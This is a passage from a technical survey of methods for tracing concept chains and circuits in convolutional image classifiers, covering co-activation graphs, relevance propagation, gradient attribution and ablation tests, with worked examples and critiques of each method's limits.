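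Here Q(s, t) is the number of times the upper word s and the lower word t occur together in the pictures being explained, P(t) is the overall frequency of t, and the sum covers the upper words already selected. The algorithm keeps the few lower words with the highest scores, then repeats this one layer down.

Suppose there are 3,000 positions beneath a selected word for a pineapple's body. A rough yellow texture fills 300 of them, or 10%, compared with 2% of positions in general, so its score is 300 × log(10/2), or about 483. Plain background fills 990 positions, or 33%, compared with 30% in general, so its score is only 990 × log(33/30), or about 94. Summit counts activations without comparing them with those in other pictures, which is why filters that respond to everything were a problem for it.

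The graph for "pineapple" in VGG-16 shows three words per layer, which the researchers labelled by looking at typical examples. The three in the top layer were "Grassy-head", "Pineapple-body" and a rough texture with a round lower edge. "Grassy-head" led down mostly to words for vegetation, and from there to green textures and diagonal lines. "Pineapple-body" led to yellow and brown textures.

The same method works for a single picture. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a pineapple as a swing, and the graph for that photograph contained words for a vertical rope shape, sand and foliage. The rope shape led down to vertical stripes and then to an isolated vertical line. ResNet-50 classified the same photograph correctly, and its graph included words that covered the pineapple.

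Every link in these graphs is statistical. The network's layout determines which positions feed which, but its weights affect the score only through the activations they produce. The independence assumption is also unrealistic, because neighbouring positions in a photograph tend to look alike, so a large patch of grass counts as many separate pieces of evidence when it may be only one.

Konforti and colleagues trained the clusters so that a simple classifier could predict the class from the number of times each word occurred. With 50 words for the last convolutional layer of a small residual network, this classifier came close to the network's own error rate of 8.8%. The words therefore kept most of the information needed to tell the classes apart, but this doesn't show that the network combined that information in the way the graph suggests.

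### Concepts learned from labelled pictures

In *CHAIN*, Wang, Cui and Wang (2020) decided what the nodes would mean before tracing anything. They used a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, such as pastures and houses, and Broden, a collection of pictures in which people have labelled colours, materials, parts and objects pixel by pixel, and scenes picture by picture. They matched these five kinds of concept to five layers of the network, from colours in an early layer to scenes at the output.

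The first step is to fit a weighted sum of the filters in a layer to the labels for each concept, so that the sum is near 1 where the concept is present and near 0 where it isn't. The weights form a vector, v, which serves as the concept's direction in that layer.

Next, they measured how a deeper concept depends on the filters in the layer before. For a single picture, they switched off random sets of those filters, ran the network again each time, and recorded the deeper concept's score. They then fitted a vector of weights, w, that predicts these scores, by minimising

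½ Σₙ h(eₙ)(w · xₙ − yₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁.

In run n, the list eₙ records which filters were on, xₙ holds their average activations, and yₙ is the deeper concept's score. The factor h makes runs with fewer filters switched off count more, because they resemble the original network more closely. The last term pushes small weights to zero.

Finally, they expressed w as a combination of as few of the earlier layer's concept directions as possible:

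w ≈ α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Suppose "pasture" depends on three filters with weights of 2, 2 and 1. If the direction for "horse" is (1, 1, 0) and the direction for "fence" is (0, 0, 1), then "pasture" is twice "horse" plus "fence". In a real pasture picture, the method traced the scene to horse, grass and fence, and then traced "horse" to torso, skin and finally orange. Wang and colleagues built a chain for a whole class by averaging the weights over the class's pictures and keeping the concepts that those pictures shared.

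CHAIN's first step is statistical because it fits filters to labels. The second step runs the network with some of its filters turned off, so its results depend on the network's weights even though no one inspects them directly. The third step is an approximation that could leave out part of w.

Wang, Cui and colleagues later tested the links in *Interpreting Bottom-up Decision-Making of CNNs via Hierarchical Inference* by strengthening one concept at a time. They moved a layer's activations along the concept's direction and measured the change in the next layer. For pictures of houses, strengthening the object "house" raised the score for the scene "house" by 0.62, and strengthening "roof" raised it by 0.49. Strengthening each of eight randomly chosen objects from outside the chain, including ice, an airplane and a bed, lowered the score by 0.15 to 0.25. One layer down, strengthening the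 parts on the chain raised the object "house" by 3.4 to 5.3, while strengthening four unrelated parts, such as a taillight, lowered it by 1.7 to 2.0.

These tests support the links, though objects like ice and airplanes are easy to tell apart from the surroundings of a house. A harder comparison would use something that often appears beside houses but isn't on the chain. The tests also use the directions the method learned, so they show that moving along the direction labelled "roof" affects the score, but not that the direction represents only roofs. Strengthening "curb" raised the score by 0.10 even for houses with swimming pools. Wang and colleagues suggest that the paved edge of a pool looks like a curb.

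### Several routes to one class

The house pictures came in three groups, showing houses with a curb, a hedge or a swimming pool. Wang and colleagues reported the effect of strengthening each concept for each group and the average effect for the class.

| Concept strengthened | All houses | With a curb | With a hedge | With a pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Hedge | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
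| Curb | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Swimming pool | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

On average, a pool seems to have almost no effect. The effect is about three times the average for houses that have a pool, and slightly negative for houses by a curb. A chain with a cut-off of 0.1 would include the pool for houses that have one, but not for the class as a whole.

Averaging can also create routes that no picture uses. In half of a class of 100 pictures, for example, filter A might excite M, which excites C. In the other half, filter B might excite M, which excites D. Counting each link separately gives 50 for A to M, B to M, M to C and M to D. The diagram then shows four routes, including A to M to D, although only two occurred. Summit counts links in this way, so the tench graph doesn't show whether "person", "fish" and "scales" contributed to "hands holding fish" in the same pictures.

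Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, kept the different routes apart. They first changed the network, retraining the top convolutional layer so that each filter responded to one part of an object, such as a bird's head. They also simplified the task to recognising one category among random pictures. For each picture, they then approximated the class score as

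y ≈ g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + b,

where x is the activation of each top-layer filter, g is its gradient, and each product gx is its contribution to the score for that picture. The gradients differ between pictures because different ReLUs are open.

The tree begins with a separate branch for every picture. The algorithm repeatedly merges two branches into a "decision mode", which has one set of gradients for all its pictures and keeps only some of the filters. It chooses merges that preserve the tree's ability to recognise the category, and it penalises each remaining mode. In principle, one mode could cover standing birds, which the network recognises by their heads, and another could cover flying birds, which it recognises by their wings.

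For VGG-16, the top level of the tree averaged between 3.8 and 5 modes per category, depending on the dataset. On one set of animal pictures, classifying with only these modes was 94.4% accurate, compared with 96.7% for the network. But the modes described individual decisions poorly. Zhang and colleagues compared each filter's contribution under the mode with its contribution in the actual picture, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average score for the same pictures was 0.23, and it rose to 0.65 with about 400 modes.

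The gradients depend on the network's weights and the state of its ReLUs, but the merging is statistical and will produce groups even if the pictures vary continuously. The size of the penalty affects how many groups it produces. The steady improvement with more modes suggests there may be no small set of sharply separate routes. The tree also covers only the step from the top convolutional layer to the score, so it can't show whether the routes differ in lower layers.

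Later work has found groups without retraining the network. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) calculates how much of a class score each filter accounts for in each picture, then fits a Gaussian mixture to the results for a class. Each component of the mixture represents a typical way of reaching the decision, and a new picture far from all of them is unusual. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies the same approach to networks that outline or locate objects in pictures of disasters.

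### When firing together passes for use

The sand in the "swing" graph may be there for the same reason that filters for wheels and asphalt fire together. Playgrounds often have sand under the swings, so a word for sand will get a high score whether sand raises the network's output for "swing", lowers it slightly, or has no effect on it. Similarly, an inference graph could link filter D in the earlier example to C because D always fired with B, even though D had no weight into C. Summit would not draw that link but might still include D as a highly active filter.

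Comparing a class with other classes removes features that appear everywhere, such as the frame of the image, but it doesn't remove sand from the swing class, because sand is more common in pictures of swings than in other pictures. Adding more pictures only gives a more precise estimate of how often sand and swings occur together.

More recent class-level summaries have the same problem. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) trains a simple classifier on each layer to detect a concept, then averages its predictions over all pictures of a class. A high average for "sand" in a late layer would mean that information about sand is still available there, but not that the class score depends on it.

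A feature can also matter often in pictures of a class without identifying the class well. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) calls a concept prevalent if it is often the most important one in pictures of the class, and reliable if its presence is likely to lead to a correct answer. A class-level count mainly measures how common a feature is, so it could rank an unreliable feature above a rarer one that almost always identifies the class.

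Activity is still useful for choosing which filters to examine. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that how selectively a filter fires for a class predicts reasonably well how much accuracy on a specific class depends on that filter, but poorly predicts the filter's effect on overall accuracy. However, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points to experiments in which switching off a filter that fired mainly for one class sometimes reduced accuracy on a different class instead.

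## Chains traced backward from the class score

A filter for sand can fire on every picture of a swing without adding anything to the score for "swing". Tracing backward deals with this problem by starting from the score. The researcher runs the network on a picture, picks a class, and divides its score among the filters in a late layer according to how much each contributed. Each filter's share is then divided among the filters that feed it, and so on down to the pixels. The result is usually an image-level chain.

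### Dividing a score among its inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, dates from 2015. A filter's relevance is its share of the class score. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the basic formula for passing relevance down:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of a unit j, zᵢⱼ is the contribution of an earlier unit i to it (activation times weight), and zⱼ is the sum of everything that goes into j, including the bias. An earlier unit that supplied a third of the sum gets a third of j's relevance. An earlier unit usually feeds many later ones, and its relevance is the total it gets from them. At the output, the chosen class starts with a relevance equal to its score, and every other class starts with zero.

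In the earlier example, C = ReLU(2A + B − 3), with A = 1 and B = 4. Suppose C's relevance is 3, the same as its activation. The sum consists of 2 from A, 4 from B and −3 from the bias. A therefore receives 2/3 × 3 = 2, B receives 4/3 × 3 = 4, and the bias receives −3. Filter D, which always fires with B, receives nothing because its weight into C is zero.

These shares add up to the 3 that C had. This property is called conservation of relevance. Each unit passes down exactly as much relevance as it received, so the total equals the class score at every layer. Here that is true only if the total includes the bias's share, so the shares in a diagram that shows only the filters may not add up to the score.

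In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each activation by the gradient of the class score. The rule is unstable when an activation is close to zero, because it divides by that activation. If C's bias were −5.9, for example, C would be 0.1. A relevance of 1 at C would then be split into 20 for A, 40 for B and −59 for the bias, and a small change in the bias would change all three shares a lot.

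Researchers have proposed other rules to avoid this. One adds a small number, ε, to the denominator, which keeps it away from zero but loses a little relevance. Another, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions. The flat rule ignores weights and activations altogether and divides relevance equally among all the inputs that the network's layout connects to a unit. For the original example, with C at 3, they give:

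| Rule | A | B | D | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Positive contributions only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 3, so we can't use conservation to tell which rule is right. The flat rule even gives D a share, which would be absurd as an explanation of C. Achtibat and colleagues use it instead to find the part of the picture that can affect a given filter. The positive rule keeps A and B in the same order as the basic rule, but it gives nothing to a filter that inhibits C. It would therefore leave out the inhibition between the left-facing and right-facing sets of dog-head detectors in InceptionV1.

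In practice, researchers combine rules. Achtibat and colleagues made the LRP heatmaps in their user study with a standard combination of the ε rule in the fully connected layers, the positive rule in the convolutional layers and the flat rule at the first layer.

### Following one filter at a time

One backward pass gives every filter in the network a relevance but doesn't record the route that relevance took. Suppose filters M and N, in the same layer, have relevances of 6 and 4, and both pass their relevance down to filters P and Q.

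| From | To P | To Q |
|---|---|---|
| M | 5 | 1 |
| N | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

An ordinary pass gives only the totals, 6 for P and 4 for Q. These would be the same if M gave 3 to each filter and N gave 3 to P and 1 to Q, so a researcher can't use them to find out what M is made of.

Concept relevance propagation, or CRP, separates the branches by masking. To trace M, the researcher starts from the class score and runs the backward pass as far as M's layer. There, the mask sets the relevance of every filter except M to zero. The pass then continues one layer down, and adding up the relevance over all positions gives each earlier filter's share of M. The formula is the same as before, with a switch mⱼ that is 1 for the chosen filter and 0 for the others:

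Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × mⱼ × Rⱼ

The researcher ranks the earlier filters, keeps the top few, and repeats the procedure for each one in a separate pass. If the researcher keeps three filters at each step, tracing M three layers down takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 passes. A single pass with only M masked in would get the first step right but mix the branches again from the second step on.

Masks in several layers can be combined to keep only the relevance that passes through all the chosen filters. The class at the top is also a mask, and changing it can greatly change a filter's relevance. In a version of VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues found two filters for round buttons and one for typical keyboard keys. All three were active on pictures of both remote controls and laptops. For the class "remote control", the round-button filters had positive relevance and the keyboard filter had negative relevance.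 For "laptop", this was almost reversed. Counting active filters would have put all three in the chain for both classes.

### A bee eater on a branch

The best example of a CRP chain comes from a photograph of a bee eater, a brightly coloured bird. Achtibat and colleagues started from filter 102 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which they labelled "animal on branch" after looking at pictures where it was relevant. They fixed the class "bee eater", masked the other filters in the layer, and kept the two filters one layer down with the largest shares of the relevance. They then repeated this for each of the two.

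Some filters in the resulting graph concern the branch, with labels such as "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby", while others concern the plumage, such as "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads". The width of each line shows how much of the upper filter's relevance goes to the lower one. So in this picture, the "animal on branch" filter depended on evidence for both the animal and the branch.

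The graph explains filter 102, not the whole decision. Its percentages are relative to that filter's relevance, so they don't measure how much of the "bee eater" score came through the filter. Keeping only two filters per step also leaves out all the smaller shares. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that different paths can activate the filter, which is plausible, but a graph of one picture shows only the paths that were active in that picture.

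A second graph traces an "animal in dry grassland" filter in a picture that VGG-16 classified as a leopard. Most of its relevance went to filters for vegetation, and some to a filter for spots. In a third graph, from a picture of a green lizard, separate passes showed that some filters beneath "lizard legs and heads" responded to the head and others to the legs, which an unmasked pass would have merged.

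The grassland result is stronger evidence that the network uses the background than the word for sand was in the "swing" graph, because relevance reaches a filter only through the weights that follow it. But it is still a calculation about the network, not an experiment on it. Achtibat and colleagues did both for an image of a man standing in water, which VGG-16 classified as "swimming trunks". The five most relevant filters in the last convolutional layer concerned his upper body, skin and hair, and the water. When the researchers switched off filters for bare skin, the network's confidence fell quickly.

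*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) tries to automate the reading of such results by giving CRP's output for VGG-16 to GPT-4o, which names the filters and writes an explanation. The explanation for a picture of an American chameleon attributes 40.62% of the influence to "lizards", 21.29% to green leaves or stems and 8.60% to a scaly texture. The five percentages in the text add up to exactly 100, so they appear to be shares among the five selected filters, though a reader could easily take them for shares of the whole decision. By comparison, in Achtibat and colleagues' analysis of a tabby cat, the most relevant filter had only 5.8% of the total relevance in its layer.

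The language model can also make an odd link sound reasonable. One of the filters relevant to a cheeseburger seemed to detect wooden sticks, and it had responded to the French fries. GPT-4o's explanation was that fries often come with cheeseburgers. That may be why the filter mattered, but GPT-4o's input included the picture and the predicted class, so it could have produced the same explanation without any evidence from the network.

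### Removing the most relevant filters

Achtibat and colleagues tested relevance scores by switching filters off. They took 250 pictures that VGG-16 had classified confidently and ranked the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer by relevance for each picture. They then set the filters' activations to zero one after another, either from the top of the ranking or from the bottom. The averages were:

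| Level | Filters needed to account for this share of relevance | Top filters switched off to cut confidence by this much | Filters left when confidence had fallen this far, starting from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 58 | 14 | 4 |
| 90% | 74 | 16 | 3 |
| 95% | 100 | 20 | 2 |

About 300 of the 512 filters did not contribute to a typical prediction. At least in this layer, a small set of filters therefore matters much more than the rest, and relevance identifies that set. In earlier layers, it took a larger fraction of the filters to account for the same share of relevance.

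The last column makes the ranking look better than it is, because the filters at the bottom count against the class (their relevance is negative), and switching them off usually raises the network's confidence. The experiment also compares the ranking only with its own reverse, so it doesn't show how well a ranking by activation would have done. And it tests each filter's relevance to the class score, not the links in a graph such as the bee eater's, which are shares of one filter's relevance that go to another.

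Relevance can also show that a chain should bypass a layer. In ResNet-34, a residual network, one layer received about 52% of the relevance on average. Another received only about 0.6%, because most of the signal went around it through the shortcuts. Switching off every filter in that layer left the network's average confidence above 80%.

A further check changed activations rather than removing them. A VGG-16 network for classifying skin lesions had learned to use the coloured plasters in many of its training pictures. Achtibat and colleagues copied the activations for a plaster into 160 pictures that had none. On average, the score for benign moles rose more than any other, and so did the relevance of the filters for plasters. In 25 other pictures, replacing a plaster's activations with those for bare skin had the opposite effect. Relevance and the score rose and fell together, as expected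 if the relevance was accurate.

### Whether people can use the result

The user study tested whether people could tell from an explanation that a network was relying on something it shouldn't. Achtibat and colleagues trained one VGG-16 network on pictures where a thick black border appeared only in 30 classes, which made it a useful clue, and another on pictures that all had the border, which made it useless. Cropping the border out lowered the first network's class score by 31.2% on average and the second's by 0.3%, so the researchers knew in advance which network relied on it.

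The participants were 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each saw 14 explanations from one method, seven for each network, and said whether the border had affected the prediction. The other four methods each produce a single heatmap of the picture.

| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
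| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

People who saw CRP explanations recognised the border's influence 89.1% of the time when it was real and ruled it out 72.6% of the time when it wasn't, where guessing would give 50%. They did much better than the other groups even though they found the explanations the least clear, while the group that did worst was the most confident.

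Part of CRP's advantage may have come from its written labels. Its explanations showed four filters with heatmaps and example pictures, and each filter had a short label. A program suggested the labels, and the researchers edited them where they thought it necessary. The other groups saw no labels. The study supports showing people the relevant filters separately, but all four filters came from one layer, so it didn't test whether a chain helps them.

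### A tree of evidence

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition*, trace backward with gradients. Their method, gradient-based activation propagation, can split a class score or any strong activation into contributions from an earlier layer. The contribution of filter k is

αₖ = average over positions of (activation × gradient),

where the gradient is that of the chosen score or activation. For C in the example, this again gives A 2 and B 4, but the bias gets no share, and the method doesn't require the contributions to add up.

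In VGG-16, the method uses only the last convolutional layer of each of the five stages (the groups of layers between poolings). It splits the class score among the filters in the fifth stage and keeps the top three. Each of these filters has many activations across the picture, so the method picks the one that contributed most and splits it among the filters in the fourth stage, again keeping the top three. It repeats this down to the first stage. If no filter appears twice, the tree has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 filters. To shrink the tree, Cheng and colleagues merge filters whose contributions come from nearly the same part of the picture.

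For a picture of a person, the tree splits "person" into evidence such as a face and a hand. The face then splits into an eye, a nose and a lower jaw, and these split into simpler patterns and finally edges. Because each split starts from one activation, the branches stay separate, as they do in CRP. The main difference is that CRP adds up a filter's relevance over the whole picture, while this method follows one position, so a "face" branch might explain only one of two faces in a picture.

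Cheng and colleagues tested each calculated contribution by replacing the filter's activations with their average and measuring how much the score or activation above it fell. The correlation between the calculated and measured contributions was 0.985 for the step from the class score to the fifth stage, and declined gradually to 0.895 for the step from the second stage to the first. Using the gradient alone, without the activation, gave correlations of only 0.42 to 0.62. Calculating the contributions took about 50 milliseconds per picture, and measuring them took about 10 seconds.

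These are good results for single links, and they come from testing links between filters directly, which Achtibat and colleagues' removal test did not do. Cheng and colleagues also ran VGG-16 with only the top 16 filters kept at each split, and this reduced network made the same prediction as the full one on almost every picture. But 16 filters with 16 inputs each give 256 branches in the fourth stage and 4,096 in the third, which has only 256 filters. The reduced network may have kept nearly all of its early filters, so its accuracy is weak evidence about a readable tree with three filters per split.

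One of their examples shows how a tree can help to diagnose a mistake. VGG-16 classified a picture of a dog as a cat, with a probability of 99%. The most important filter in the fifth stage accounted for 32.3% of the decision. The filter that contributed most to it responded strongly to the dog's ear, and the pictures that activated this filter most showed cats' ears. When Cheng and colleagues covered the ear, the network classified the picture as a dog, with a probability of 65%. This confirms that the ear caused the error, but not that the two filters are linked, because covering the ear affects every filter that responds to that part of the picture.

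The trees also included filters that responded to the background. In a picture of a boat, the filter that responded to the boat got its largest contribution from a filter that responded to the sea. Across a labelled set of photographs, Cheng and colleagues also found that filters in the trees for birds, boats and trains often matched the usual surroundings of each.

### Refining a chain layer by layer

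Cross-layer attribution, introduced by Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, also multiplies activation by gradient, but it doesn't start from the class score. The researcher chooses a set of pictures that share a concept, and the method measures every link between neighbouring layers:

link(m, n) = average over pictures of |activation of m| × gradient of n's strength with respect to m.

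The strength of n is a single number for its whole feature map. A high value for the link from m to n means that m was active in these pictures and that making it more active would strengthen n. Inhibitory links have negative values, so they rank last.

The researcher also decides how many filters to keep in each layer. The method first picks the first-layer filters with the highest total links to the next layer. It then picks the second-layer filters with the strongest links from those, and continues to the last layer. These first choices can be poor, so the method goes back and forth through the layers, reselecting filters by their links to the ones already selected, until the selection stops changing.

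An invented example, in which the chain keeps one filter per layer, shows why the repetition helps. Filter P has a link of 6 to S and 4 to T, a total of 10. Filter Q has a link of 9 to S and none to T. The method starts with P because its total is higher, then picks S because it has the strongest link to P. On the way back, it replaces P with Q, whose link to S is stronger, so the final chain contains the link of 9 instead of 6. In a larger network, the process can still end with a chain that isn't the strongest.

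Rajaram and colleagues tried the method on the car detector in InceptionV1. Using 100 pictures of cars and five filters per layer, it found all four filters in the diagram that Olah and colleagues had drawn by hand: the detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, and the car detector itself. It also found other filters that responded to cars. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods use different information. But the hand-drawn diagram included only a selection of filters, and nobody knows the complete list that InceptionV1 uses for cars.

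### CatFish, a test with known parts

For a better standard of comparison, Rajaram and colleagues made a set of pictures called CatFish. They chose ten ImageNet classes that differ clearly in meaning, including tabby, pajama, joystick, loafer and sports car, and combined them into 20 paired classes, such as "tabby-pajama". Each picture contains one photograph from each of the two original classes, both shrunk to 100 by 100 pixels and placed without overlap on a plain background of 300 by 300 pixels. Each pair has 3,000 training pictures, or 60,000 in all, and 150 test pictures made from different photographs.

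They then trained an InceptionV1, pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise the 20 pairs. To recognise a picture as "tabby-pajama", the network needs to detect both a tabby and pajamas. If a chain for "tabby" is correct, removing it should impair recognition of the classes that contain a tabby without affecting the others.

Rajaram and colleagues found the chain for a concept using 25 pictures that each showed the concept twice, such as a picture of two tabbies. They traced the chain through the last three layers and tried chains of many sizes. For comparison, they also selected filters at random, by activation and by weight size.

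Their main intervention, edge pruning, removes the connections between the chain's first two layers in four steps:

1. Run the network normally and save the activations in both layers.
2. Set the chain's filters in the first layer to zero and compute the second layer again.
3. Restore every filter in the second layer that isn't part of the chain to its saved activation.
4. Run the rest of the network from there.

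Because of the third step, the loss can reach the output only through the chain's own filters in the second layer, so the intervention tests the links as well as the filters. A stronger intervention, circuit pruning, sets the chain's filters to zero in every layer of the chain and holds all other filters in those layers at their normal activations.

Edge pruning had almost no effect on accuracy when the filters were chosen at random or by the size of their weights. Removing the most active filters lowered accuracy on the classes containing the concept, and removing the filters found by cross-layer attribution lowered it much more. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly because the network no longer misclassified their images as the damaged classes. The chains also overlapped surprisingly little with the sets of most active filters. Some filters fired strongly on pictures of a concept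 but had little effect on the output, which is the same problem with counting activity seen in the "swing" example.

With the chain for "sports car" removed, the network gave pictures of a sports car and a loafer roughly equal probability of belonging to every class containing a loafer, including "pajama-loafer" and "shopping cart-loafer". It could still detect the loafer but could no longer identify the object beside it. The effect was gradual, as removing a larger chain for "tabby" lowered the probability of the right answer more than removing a small one.

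Rajaram and colleagues next asked whether the chain for a pair of concepts consists of the chains for its two parts. They traced "tabby-pajama" from 25 pictures of that class, allowing twice as many filters per layer as for a single concept, and found a high overlap with the combined chains for "tabby" and "pajama". In one comparison, the chains for "tabby-pajama" and "tabby-joystick" shared five filters across three layers, and the pictures that most strongly activated those filters showed tabbies. The method chose mostly the same filters when the number allowed per layer changed slightly. The overlap between chains of neighbouring sizes never fell below 0.85, where 1 means identical sets.

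The overlap between a pair and its parts is weaker evidence than the removal experiments. Pictures of "tabby-pajama" contain tabbies, so a method that selects active filters with large gradients will tend to pick tabby filters for them, regardless of how the network combines the two parts.

CatFish also makes the task easier than usual. The network had already learned all ten parts as separate ImageNet classes, and the pictures keep them apart on a plain background. In a photograph of a bee eater, the feathers and the branch touch, and no one has a list of the parts the network should detect. Even for CatFish pictures, whose composition is known, no one knows which filters the network uses for a tabby. The experiment therefore shows that removing a chain has the right effect, but it can't show that the chain contains every filter for tabbies, or only those. Rajaram and colleagues name another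 limitation, which is that the researcher must decide in advance how many filters the method keeps in each layer.

Rajaram and colleagues also tested circuit pruning outside CatFish, on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. A written label in a picture can mislead CLIP, so it may classify a red traffic light as green if the words "green traffic light" are written over it. They traced a chain for written text from 50 pictures and removed it. Accuracy on pictures with misleading labels rose from 3% to 87% after they removed 6% of the connections in one layer.

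### When the later weights hardly matter

One objection to backward attribution is that some rules produce nearly the same result whichever class they start from, because they average relevance at each layer. Suppose each layer has a left and a right unit, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit on the same side in the layer below and 40% to the unit on the other side. The explanation for "cat" starts with all its relevance on the left, and the one for "dog" starts with all of it on the right. After two steps down, the left unit holds 52% of the relevance for "cat" and 48% for "dog".

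| Layers down | "Cat": left / right | "Dog": left / right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| 1 | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 |
| 2 | 52 / 48 | 48 / 52 |
| 3 | 50.4 / 49.6 | 49.6 / 50.4 |

After three layers, the two explanations are almost the same, and swapping the weights that separate cats from dogs at the top would barely change them. The positive rule can cause this because all its shares are positive. Rules that keep negative shares can preserve the difference. If each unit passed 150% down and −50% across, the relevance for "cat" would be 250 and −150 after two layers. Small differences also grow, which is one reason such rules give noisy results.

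The objection applies more to the ranking of filters many layers below the class score, where the averaging can build up, than to the individual links in a chain. CRP computes each link in a single step down from one filter, so the averaging can't build up within it. The evidence near the output is reassuring, because the button filters had opposite relevance for "laptop" and "remote control", which would be impossible if the later weights didn't matter.

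Cheng and colleagues tested their own method for this fault. They replaced the weights of ResNet-18, a small residual network, with random ones, starting from the top layer and working down, and compared the method's heatmaps before and after. The heatmaps changed substantially, and they also changed when the network was trained on randomly shuffled labels. Both results are evidence that this method, which uses signed gradients, doesn't have the fault, but they don't show the same for the positive rule. Passing these tests is also only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can depend on all the weights and still be wrong.

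### When the gradient is zero

Gradients cause a different problem where a unit saturates, meaning that its output has reached a limit and more input no longer changes it. A single ReLU is enough to produce this. Let

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

As x rises from 0 to 1, y also rises from 0 to 1, but y stays at 1 for larger values of x. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient assigns x no contribution, even though setting x to 0 would lower y from 1 to 0. The basic LRP rule has the same fault, since it assigns all of y's relevance to the constant 1. For a similar reason, these methods can miss two filters that can replace each other.

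Starting from the class score instead of the probability avoids one common case of saturation, because a probability near 100% hardly changes in response to anything. Cheng and colleagues' correlations with actual removal also suggest that saturation had little effect in VGG-16 over a single step. But their experiment changed only one filter at a time, and only to its average. Gradients predict small changes like this best, so larger changes could reveal more saturation.

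A more general solution is to average the gradient between a baseline input and the actual one. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods in the user study, does this, as do the path contributions that Liu and colleagues published in 2026. In the example, the gradient is 1 while x rises from 0 to 1 and zero while it rises from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives x a contribution of 1, which is the whole output. The result depends on the baseline, though, and starting from x = 1 instead of x = 0 would make the contribution zero again.

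## Chains found by switching filters off

Researchers compute relevance and gradients on an unaltered network. To build a chain by ablation, they test each link experimentally by switching filters off. The results depend on how many filters they switch off at once and what values replace those filters' outputs.

### Sufficient and necessary

A circuit is sufficient if it can do a job on its own, such as keeping the class score within 10% of its original value. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, tests sufficiency by switching off everything except the circuit. A circuit is necessary if the network can't do the job when only the circuit is switched off.

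A filter can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose filters P and Q both have an activation of 1, and compare two scores that a network could compute from them:

| Filters left on | min(1, P + Q) | ReLU(P + Q − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 1 |
| P only | 1 | 0 |
| Q only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If the score is min(1, P + Q), P is sufficient but not necessary, because Q alone is enough. If the score is ReLU(P + Q − 1), P is necessary but not sufficient, because the score is zero unless both are active.

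Switching off one filter at a time gives misleading results for the min(1, P + Q) score. Removing either P or Q alone changes nothing, but removing both reduces the score to zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this kind to show that gradients fail here too. A ReLU network can compute the score as 1 − ReLU(1 − P − Q), whose gradient is zero wherever P + Q is above 1. In the earlier saturation example, setting x to zero revealed the effect that the gradient missed. Here, ablation also misses the effect unless both filters are removed together.

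Shrikumar and colleagues propose comparing the score with its value at a reference point, such as P = Q = 0, and dividing the difference among the inputs. The score rises by 1, so P and Q get 0.5 each. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, gives the same answer by averaging a filter's effect over every order of removal. P has no effect if it is removed first and an effect of 1 if it is removed second. But both methods also give each filter 0.5 when the score is ReLU(P + Q − 1), so a researcher can't tell from the shares whether the network needs both filters or just one.

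Removing several filters at once can settle that, but there are many combinations to test. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 alone has 130,816 pairs of filters and more than 22 million groups of three.

### Smallest circuits

Removing one filter at a time can also make filters look essential when they aren't. Suppose a score is S + M − N, where S, M and N are the outputs of three filters, and M and N are always equal. Removing M lowers the score and removing N raises it, but removing both leaves it unchanged. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a logical circuit with the same structure. A common search procedure fails on circuits like these. It goes through the filters one by one and drops each one whose removal hardly changes the output, so it would keep S, M and N even though S is enough by itself.

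Hadad and colleagues connect sufficiency and necessity through what they call blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of filters that includes at least one filter from every sufficient circuit. Every sufficient circuit must therefore contain at least one filter from every blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest sufficient circuit. For the score min(1, P + Q), that is either P or Q alone. Since each is sufficient, the smallest blocking set contains both, and a researcher has to remove both to destroy the score.

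This result assumes that adding filters to a working circuit never breaks it. That isn't true of S + M − N, where S works alone but S and M together give the wrong score. Hadad and colleagues prove that the assumption holds under certain conditions, one of which is that the circuit keeps working for all activations of the other filters within a given range. Checking this is slow, so they searched only for blocking sets of up to three components, in networks much smaller than VGG-16.

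### Zero or the average

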